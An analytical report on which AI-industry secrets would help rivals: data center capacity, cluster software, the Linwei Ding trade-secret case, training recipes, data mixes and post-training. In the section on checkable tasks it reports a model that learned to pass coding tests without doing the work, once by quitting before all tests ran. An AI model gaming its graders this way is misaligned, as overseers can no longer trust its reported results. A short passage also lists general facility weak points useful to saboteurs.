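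These methods measure what a site could do. Some halls may be empty, and a satellite image can't show whether busy chips are training a model or answering users. Wasil and colleagues think the energy delivered to a site would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOPs it performs, but perhaps one accurate enough to catch only large violations. They also list ways to hide a site, such as building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant.

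When a state hides a data center like this, the secret is its location. An honest state would have no such secret under a treaty that requires states to declare their large sites. Knowing a declared site's capacity would still help a rival somewhat in guessing how large a model the developer could train next, but the rival can already get most of that information from the formula.

### Racks and networks

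Inside the buildings, the chips sit in servers and the servers in racks. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, so a slow network between them leaves expensive chips idle.

Nvidia publishes reference designs for clusters, which specify how many servers go into a rack, how much power and cooling they need, and how to wire the switches. A rival that buys the same chips can start from the same plan. Nvidia benefits from publishing the designs because customers who can build a working cluster buy more chips. Some developers also publish engineering papers. In 2023, Google engineers described how they joined 4,096 of Google's fourth-generation AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), through optical switches that can rearrange the connections between the chips.

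What Google withholds is clearer than usual because US prosecutors had to describe it in public. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, names the four main components of a TPU and explains what each does. It also explains that Google mounts TPUs in custom machines, fills racks with the machines and connects the racks into a supercomputer. Prosecutors treated none of this as secret. The trade secrets were in the instruction sets, communication protocols, internal specifications and design documents that an engineer would need to build the system.

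A rival gains little from an outline that it could assemble from published papers. The engineering files are worth more, but how much more depends on the chips. Google buys its graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company and builds custom machines to hold them, so the designs for those machines could help anyone who can buy similar chips. Specifications for Google's TPUs would mainly help a company that designs its own chips.

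### Keeping thousands of chips working

In most large training runs, each chip does its share of a step, the chips combine their results, and they all start the next step together. One dead chip or loose cable can therefore stop the whole run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

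After each stop, the cluster's software has to find the fault, work around the broken machine and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If the cluster runs for 30 minutes between stops and each recovery takes ten minutes, it does useful work 75 percent of the time. Better software that cut recovery to two minutes would raise that share to 94 percent, and the same chips would do 1.25 times as much training.

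That improvement works like a compute multiplier of 1.25. By the earlier formula, it is worth about 2.4 months of ordinary progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1.5 months if it improves sixfold. These estimates are rough because the recovery times are invented, and they leave out the effect on the largest clusters. With a ten-minute recovery, a cluster of a million chips would stop after every three minutes of running and spend about three quarters of its time restarting. Good software affects how large a run is worth attempting, and a developer with poor software can't fully make up for it by buying more chips.

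Developers have published some of this know-how too. In 2024, engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described how they kept training jobs running on more than 10,000 chips. A company that reads such a paper learns the ideas but still has to write the code and find the faults that appear only at scale.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centers. For about a year from May 2022, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*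 (2026) reports that they claimed 105 of them as trade secrets.

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that decides which chips work on which task and in what order. In a document Ding circulated that November, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

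The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, which fall into four groups.

| What the files covered | Part of the cluster | What a power or traffic meter could show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction sets, protocols and specifications for TPU chips | Chip design | Nothing about the design |
| Design, performance and operation of TPU and GPU machines and systems | Servers and racks | Total power, and average power per chip if the observer knows how many chips there are |
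| Software that lets TPUs and GPUs communicate and assigns them work | Cluster software | Pauses and restarts, if the readings are frequent enough |
| A chip component and software for Google's SmartNIC, a custom network card | Internal network | How much data moves, if the meter sits on internal links |

Neither kind of meter could have revealed what was in these files. A power meter measures the combined effect of the chips, software and workload, and many different designs could produce the same reading. A traffic meter that counts data entering and leaving the site would miss what Google's network cards do inside it. The third row comes closest to a leak, because an observer with frequent readings might notice that a cluster recovers from faults in two minutes, and so learn that such a fast recovery is possible. That might encourage a rival's engineers, but they would still have to write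 the software.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those counts for lack of sufficient evidence but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

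On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

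The case is the best public evidence that cluster know-how can be valuable. According to Bloomberg Government, prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and exploit work that took Google ten years and millions of dollars. Ding evidently thought so too, since he told potential investors several times that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A startup investor took a 7 percent stake in Zhisuan, though it may have been paying for Ding's experience more than for any documents.

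The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they later argued in a memo that Google had suffered no actual loss, citing Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company going. Chhabria still considered the recommended range of zero to six months in prison too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The light sentence doesn't mean the files were worth little, because a more capable thief with chips and a team might have got much more out of them.

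The two sides also disagreed about how closely Google had guarded the files. Prosecutors said Google restricted access to employees whose jobs required it, while the defence said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury accepted that Google had taken reasonable measures. But if the defence's figure is even roughly right, a host state that rejected a power meter to protect secrets like these would have to explain why the meter worried it more than giving so many people access.

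### Facility details as a guide for saboteurs

Facility details are more useful to a saboteur than to a competitor. A data center depends on its power feeds, cooling and external fiber cables. Chips shut themselves down when their cooling fails, so a brief failure may only delay work. Losing a large transformer is worse, because a replacement can take a year or more to arrive.

An attacker with missiles or drones needs little information beyond satellite images. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned four entities, partly for supplying satellite images that enabled Iranian strikes on American forces in the Middle East, according to the US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026). A substation beside a data center is at least as easy to photograph as those military targets, and it doesn't move. Refusing inspectors would therefore do little to protect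 a site from such an attack.

A small team planning major sabotage without being noticed has more to learn from someone who has been inside. A visitor could find out whether two supposedly separate power feeds pass through the same room, which cooling loops lack a spare pump, and how much of the site the backup generators can carry. The visitor might also read the maker and model of the control equipment off a label, which would help a hacker look for known flaws. An attacker who knew these weak points could use a small explosive charge or a few lines of malicious code to do damage that might otherwise take an air strike.

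This kind of secret also stays useful much longer than a training technique. A rival's own research may overtake a stolen method in months, but a map of power feeds stays accurate until somebody rebuilds them. The map could become more dangerous if developers start using the site for more important models.

For a host state, sabotage is a better reason to restrict access to a site than the risk that a rival will copy its layout. The risk of sabotage justifies concern about detailed plans and people walking through the halls, but much less concern about a single reading of total power. An inspector can take that reading where the supply enters the site, at a substation that is usually visible from the air. Separate meters on each feed and cooling loop would show more precisely what the site is doing, but inspectors would need a plan of the feeds and loops to interpret the readings, and the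 same plan would help a saboteur.

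## Architectures and pretraining recipes

A better training recipe can make up for having far fewer chips. DeepSeek trained V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, in 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta spent about 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, uses this comparison to show that better algorithms can get much more out of a limited supply of chips. Any rival would have wanted a recipe like DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek published most of it in December 2024.

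### The parts of a recipe

A recipe starts with the architecture. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, but the model has to store some numbers for each earlier token, so long texts soon fill a chip's memory. Developers have tried several designs that use less memory. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, saved a lot of memory but reduced quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. A mixture-of-experts model also needs a routing design, because it divides tokens among parts called experts. The routing design sets how many experts the model has, how many of them process each token, and how the model avoids sending most tokens to a few experts.

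The optimizer is the rule that turns each measured error into an adjustment of the weights. Developers decide how large to make the adjustments, how gradually to increase them at the start of a run (the warmup) and how to reduce them toward the end. They also choose the numerical precision. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 speeds up the arithmetic, but rounding errors can ruin a run if the developer uses 8 bits in the wrong places.

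Data order covers the mix of text at each stage and the form in which it is fed to the model. Scaling rules let a developer test settings on small models and carry them over to a large one. The last part of a recipe is the record of what failed, which may exist only as abandoned code or in the memory of the engineer who wrote the code.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

DeepSeek's technical report covers nearly all of these parts, but it gives much more detail about the final choices than about how the company reached them.

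| Part of the recipe | What DeepSeek disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A design that compresses the stored numbers, with its dimensions | How rejected designs did at full size |
| Expert routing | 256 experts per layer plus one that every token uses, with 8 of the 256 chosen for each token, and a method for balancing the load | Most of the alternatives it tried |
| Optimizer | The optimizer (AdamW) and the full schedule of adjustment sizes | The tests behind those settings |
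| Precision | Which calculations use 8 bits and which need more | Little |
| Data | 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code than its previous model | Sources, filters and exact proportions |
| Compute | 2,048 chips, with hours for each stage of the final run | Compute for all earlier experiments |

DeepSeek also released the weights and, in early 2025, some of its infrastructure code, but not the complete training code or the dataset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its cost figure excludes experiments, including ablations, which remove one component at a time to show how much it contributes. Without the ablation results, a reader knows which choices worked together but not which of them mattered.

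Expert routing accounts for most of the difference in pretraining compute between DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3 uses 37 billion active parameters per token, so C = 6ND puts its pretraining compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 11.5 times as much, close to the elevenfold difference in chip-hours. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so most of the difference comes from how many parameters each uses per token. Google researchers had described expert routing in 2017, and DeepSeek's achievement was making it work well at V3's size.

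Buck and Anders note that other open-weight developers also withhold data mixes. As safety researchers, they don't consider this very important, but a competitor would probably care more, especially if Ho is right that better data explains much of the field's progress.

### How much private recipes explain

In February 2026 Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's private methods. They fitted the following equation to the MMLU-Pro scores and estimated compute of their 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025:

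ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, so the equation cannot predict scores above 100 percent. The period effect measures what the whole field learned from one period to the next. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and date. The remainder is specific to the individual model. The estimate for b was 0.79, so a model that scored 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

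Dividing any of the other effects by b and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The shared gain was 7.5x between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024). The largest developer effects, for Nvidia and Microsoft, were about 61x, and the study found these large differences mainly among developers of smaller models.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in scores and the developer's identity explained 14 to 18 percent (up to 34 percent in some narrower samples). Shared progress explained little, and almost half of the variation was specific to individual models. For the best model of each period, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. They also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score above a fixed threshold of 15 percent.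 The contributions to each of the two comparisons, in log-odds, are as follows.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, corrected for guessing | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
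| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

The results differ partly because the two comparisons cover developers with different goals. Frontier developers adopt whatever efficiency gains they can but also spend far more on compute, and a 5,000-fold increase in compute far outweighs a 7.5x efficiency gain. Developers of small models try to reach a known score with less compute, so better methods have to account for the whole improvement. Experiments on small models also take less compute, which may give a good team more chances to tune them.

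Recipes could still be useful to a rival despite the frontier result. The 5,000-fold increase took place over about two years, and the gap between competitors at any one time is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a single year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. For a company with a tenth of its rival's compute, a stolen recipe with a multiplier of 5 would close about 70 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

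### Weak points in the MIT figures

Much of the compute data is estimated, and some of it looks wrong. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what C = 6ND gives if N counts all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives a figure 18 times lower. The higher figure probably helps explain why DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, gets a multiplier of only 2.3x, and the study may also understate the multipliers of other mixture-of-experts developers.

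The error also matters for the study's main check on its frontier result. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from an outside website, which left V3 as the top model. Growth in compute since Llama 2 70B then contributed 1.5 in log-odds, twice as much as shared progress. With V3's active parameters and the same value of b, compute's contribution falls to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. This is only a rough correction, because refitting the whole equation would shift the other numbers too, but it weakens the evidence that compute dominates.

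The GPT-4.5 comparison depends on the outside website's compute estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the real figure was a tenth of that, the contribution of compute would drop from 2.9 to about 2.1 and still be the largest. GPT-4.5 would also look much less inefficient, because the equation rates a model as less efficient when it scores worse than its estimated compute predicts. The 80 to 90 percent figure is therefore less certain than it sounds, though compute very likely remained the largest single cause.

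The developer effects are least precise for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significant either. The estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft are much more precise, but they combine the effects of methods, data and help from larger models. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by trimming a larger model and then training the trimmed model to imitate the original. The study's compute figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the second step alone, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

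The 809 models are also not all independent cases, since 770 of them come from 211 base models, many as fine-tuned versions. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the compute those models use while answering couldn't be counted. Adding ten of them reduced the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, but compute was still the largest factor. Repeating the analysis with a mathematics benchmark gave a similar ranking but larger gaps between models, so the size of a company's advantage depends on the test.

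### Techniques that pay off only at scale

A stolen technique may do nothing for a rival that works at a smaller scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago divided techniques into those that help at every size and those that help only with a lot of compute. They added several techniques to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured how much compute each saved. Three techniques that work at any size gave a combined compute saving of 3.5x. Multi-query attention saved no compute in training, because such a small model doesn't run short of memory.

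The largest gains in Josephson's survey of the literature came from techniques that need scale. The transformer and its offshoots dominate that group, with gains of 10x to 50x at large scale, and he guesses that scale-dependent techniques account for around 99 percent of the total historical improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Josephson's own experiments are modest evidence, since they cover one small model and leave out post-training. He also classified techniques partly from published accounts, without testing each one at several sizes.

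A company therefore gains less from stealing a frontier recipe only if its compute is far below the scale at which the techniques start to work. DeepSeek had fewer and weaker chips than its American competitors, and Josephson points out that its most effective techniques were ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit from them, but a university laboratory or a small state would not.

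Finding a technique can take much less compute than using it fully. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. A team limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could still have developed about half of them. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, raised a related objection to Josephson's argument. He said that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s.

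Secrets that anyone can discover with eight chips probably don't stay secret for long, because many people can look for them. Discoveries that take many more chips are better protected, but the rivals that could use them are mostly large companies that could repeat the work themselves. Theft would therefore make a lasting difference only to a fairly narrow group of developers, those with enough chips to use a technique but too few to spare for finding it. Several Chinese companies probably belong to that group.

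### The claim that recipes are like weapons designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for guarding recipes in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the secrets behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. He expected American companies to be years ahead in algorithms by default. He thought keeping that lead secret could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, whereas export controls on chips might triple Chinese developers' costs.

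Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, so a two-year lead amounts to 10x and a four-year lead to 100x. He also expected a new training method to replace plain scaling as developers ran out of training text, and he thought China would stay stuck without it.

An advantage as large as 10x is plausible. Amodei says frontier companies occasionally find a single technique worth that much, and the differences among developers in the MIT data range well beyond that. The 100x figure would require a rival to learn nothing important for four years, from its own work or from published papers. The MIT estimates don't suggest that the leaders were pulling that far ahead. In the frontier comparison, the shared gain was 7.5x, while the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects was only about 2.4x. The 2.4x figure is very imprecise,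 but if anything, the field's shared knowledge seems to have grown faster than any one company's private advantage.

Events since 2024 have also gone against Aschenbrenner's forecast that everyone else would fall far behind. DeepSeek published V3's recipe six months after his essays appeared. By January 2025, a Chinese developer had released open-weight reasoning models, which fit his description of the next breakthrough quite well. Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have many important algorithmic secrets, since open-weight models aren't far behind despite having less compute and worse data. They caution that open-weight developers probably trained heavily on the outputs of closed models, so the gap between the models understates the gap in algorithms.

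Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that the gap stayed small because the secrets leaked. He predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, and nobody outside the intelligence services can rule that out. Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee in April that American companies were vulnerable to hacking and to insiders who might take algorithmic secrets. She also said that Chinese scientists and engineers were innovative and that policy shouldn't assume China's progress rests solely on theft. Her position is easier to defend than either extreme, because DeepSeek's published work shows that a Chinese company can develop good techniques itself but doesn't show whether it or others have also stolen some.

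The 2026 case for secrecy is more conditional. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that stolen insights could compress years of progress, but they take no position on which ones deserve protection. Their highest security level shows what weapons-grade secrecy would involve: researchers would work in physically separate, shielded buildings, could not work on insights from home, and would observe a cooling-off period before moving between the most sensitive projects. Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow American research by around 10 percent. Measures this strict could easily slow it more, even though their purpose is to protect its lead.

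The weapons analogy also fails because a pretraining recipe loses its value quickly in a field that improves severalfold a year. A bomber design keeps its military value for decades, and a rival that obtains the plans can study the aircraft's weaknesses for as long as it flies. The analogy would fit better if AI systems began to do most AI research and a lead of a few months became much more valuable. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of such a system's weights, and his argument is stronger for that case than for today's recipes.

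### A correction that some companies kept private

Even without a lead of several years, a secret can be valuable if it would correct a rival's mistake. *Situational Awareness* gives an example. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it would work in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The following year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. German physicists had no American figure to check it against, and their project pursued heavy water instead. Historians still argue over how much Bothe's error mattered.

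Some companies may also have known the correct rule for choosing a model's size before it was published. DeepMind published it in the Chinchilla paper in March 2022, correcting the advice in OpenAI's 2020 paper. Buck and Anders say people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule earlier, but they don't say when the companies learned it or how they know this. If they are right, those companies knew for a while that their competitors were following bad advice, some of which their own staff had written. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei all worked on the 2020 paper and later co-founded Anthropic.

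DeepMind's fitted loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the secret could save. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula predicts that a model with about 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Knowing the correct rule would therefore have cut compute by a factor of about 2.6, or roughly ten months of ordinary progress if efficiency improves threefold a year. For the 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia trained on 270 billion tokens, the factor is above 5. The formula is less reliable for these models because they are far from its best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the saving would clearly have been much larger than the few weeks of progress that a developer slightly off that ratio could gain today by correcting it.

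*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons the correction took so long. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required training many models. The first reason probably matters more, because DeepMind's test runs were all small, although their cost does add up. Once the mistake became expensive, several companies had a reason to look for it, and at least one published what it found. The secret lasted at most 26 months, counting from the 2020 paper, and probably much less.

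Hints may also have got out before the paper. In a 2021 Q&A, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that GPT-4 would use a lot more compute without being much bigger than GPT-3, which is close to the Chinchilla result. Participants in one online discussion, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, disagreed about whether he had said that the model would train for longer or someone had inferred it. Either way, an attentive competitor could have tested the idea.

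### Failures and tacit skill

The 2020 mistake came from details that a reader could easily skip. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older rule on two datasets and traced its disagreement with DeepMind's to how OpenAI's researchers counted the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warmup, and a failure to adjust the optimizer's settings for models of different sizes. Correcting these brought the results into close agreement with DeepMind's. OpenAI's team was among the best in the world, yet its choice of warmup helped mislead most of the field for two years.

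This sort of skill is hard to steal by copying documents, because the people who have it may not know which of their habits matter. The benefit of a technique also depends on the model's other components. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that combined improvements can yield less than the product of their separate effects, so a technique that halved its inventor's compute use might save a thief much less in a different model.

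A reader's comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a possible measure of how much skill matters. It compares DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher with two families of models whose developers published their methods in 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had sized it by the older, mistaken rule. The commenter found nothing in Gopher's paper that explained the difference. The post's author replied that better data could explain it, since DeepMind trained on about 2.1 terabytes of books and the others on about a twentieth of that. Skill and data are both plausible explanations, and either way DeepMind had an advantage that two years of published research had not erased.

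A company can't count on a good result even when it knows all its own secrets. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among one developer's models. Part of that spread probably reflects models built for special purposes, but a thief with a complete copy of one company's methods would presumably face a similar spread.

Records of failed experiments would be easier for a competitor to use than skill, and companies have less reason to publish them. DeepSeek's paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, is an exception because it describes two approaches the company tried and dropped. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI's staff probably learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself produce massive gains. A competitor that knew this could have used its chips for something else.

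A list of failed experiments can save a rival a lot of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses half its compute for experiments and nine in ten fail. A rival with the full list could skip the failures and nearly double the compute for its main run, which is worth about as much as a good algorithmic insight. But the rival would have to trust the list. An idea may have failed because of a bug or because the cluster was too small, and a rival that ruled it out would miss a technique that works. The engineers who ran the experiment are the most likely to know why it failed, so a company that wants this knowledge may do better to hire them than to steal their notes.

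## Training data and post-training methods

DeepSeek, Alibaba and most other open-weight developers keep their training data private even though they give away models that cost millions of dollars to train. This suggests that they value the data more than the model, but they also have a legal reason to keep it private. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and publishing training sources would make such lawsuits easier to bring. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is valuable, and experiments that change the data while holding compute fixed are better evidence.

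### Choosing, mixing and rewriting text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, which is full of advertising, duplicates and junk. *DataComp-LM* (Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides 240 trillion tokens of web text and a standard training setup, so that researchers can compare filters by training the same model on whatever each filter keeps. The team's best filter, a small classifier trained to recognize text resembling chatbot instructions and popular explanations on Reddit, kept about a tenth of the text.

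The team used the filtered text to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test. The previous best model with fully public data scored 6.6 points lower and used more compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose data is private, scored about the same as the new model but took 6.6 times as much compute. That gap overstates the public dataset's advantage, because Meta kept training long after extra tokens had stopped helping much. Even so, researchers using public web pages matched a large company's private data on one important test, with a valuable filter that anyone can now copy.

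Developers also decide how much of the training text should be code, books, scientific papers or web pages. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, to test how much these proportions matter. They trained a 280-million-parameter model, raising the share of the sources it still had most to learn from. They then used the resulting proportions to train an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with an identical model trained for the same number of steps on the Pile's default mix.

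The new mix raised average accuracy on a set of test tasks by 6.5 percentage points. It also matched the default mix's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps, a compute multiplier of 2.6. By the earlier formula, that equals about ten months of ordinary progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or six months if it improves sixfold.

A rival could seldom gain that much by stealing a data mix. The Pile's creators had set its proportions by hand, which left plenty of room for improvement. On another dataset, whose proportions Google had already tuned, the same method only matched the existing mix. A competent developer that has tuned its own mix might therefore gain very little from someone else's. A rival could also run the search itself with modest compute, because the method found good proportions using a model about 30 times smaller than the one later trained on them.

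Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had an open-weight model rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner styles, such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. At the same pretraining compute, models trained on a mix of original and rewritten pages predicted unfamiliar text more than 10 percent better on a standard measure, and training went about three times faster. The test models were small, and a developer starting with cleaner text would gain less. Rewriting also takes compute, though a developer can reuse the rewritten text.

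Multiplying the gains from mixing and rewriting would give a factor of nearly 8, or almost two years of progress at the rate of threefold per year. The real combined gain would surely be smaller, because both methods partly make up for the same bad text.

A large collection of user conversations is hard for a rival to copy, unlike a data filter. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can contain sensitive personal information. A developer can learn from such conversations what people ask for and where the model fails them. A competitor with few users would lack comparable data even if it learned exactly how OpenAI sorts its conversations.

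### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Much recent progress in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. It works best when a program can check the answer. The model might attempt the same mathematics problem 16 times, and a grader gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek's version, which it published in February 2024, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

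adjustment = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an adjustment of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

A training task is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As their models improve, developers' old tasks lose value, so they need a steady supply of new ones at the right difficulty. A rival that is a generation behind might find the old tasks about right for its own model, so a task bank may stay useful to a thief for longer than to its owner.

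A mathematics problem needs only a correct answer to check against, but most other tasks need an environment. An environment consists of a working copy of the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository, an imitation website or a folder of client documents, and a grader that judges the result. For code, the grader can run tests. For a legal memo, an expert might write a checklist for another model to mark the memo against.

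Building a grader that the model can't cheat is difficult. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned during training to pass coding tests without doing the work, in one case by making the program quit before all the tests had run. A developer that has found and closed many such loopholes has know-how that outsiders can't see in the finished model. Much of this know-how, unlike an engineer's skill, is written down in the training environment's files, so a thief who copied them would get the fixes too.

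Training on checkable tasks alone doesn't produce a good assistant. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's R1, learned to reason well but mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek published the steps it used to fix this. It went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Next it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them from ordinary work such as writing and answering factual questions. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with scores from models trained to recognize helpful and harmless answers.

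American companies have disclosed less about this combination. Buck and Anders write that very little is public about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with training for ability. A commenter on their post thinks character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes a specification for its models' behavior and Anthropic has worked on an open implementation. Both views may be right, because a company can publish the behavior it wants without publishing the order and proportions of the training that produces it. A competitor can study that behavior by using the model, so stealing the method would mainly save it some failed attempts.

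### The price of expert work

Many of the harder tasks come from paid professionals. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and others to write and check training material for AI developers. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, writes tasks based on invented cases. One task is to prepare the social history of a pupil who needs special support, using a case file of interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers. Kozak's team has 40 contractors, and she thinks the project has at least several hundred people.

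Work like this has become expensive. According to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed in November 2026 that the company's gross revenue had reached $250 million in the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, from more than 100 customers. Earlier that year, Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, cited a report of revenue of about $1 billion a year and wrote that Mercor paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year. Foody gave his figure while announcing a funding round, and it includes sales to ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. Even heavily discounted, it is a very large sum for one supplier among several.

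Spending figures for environments are harder to find because developers don't publish them. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been much higher or lower.

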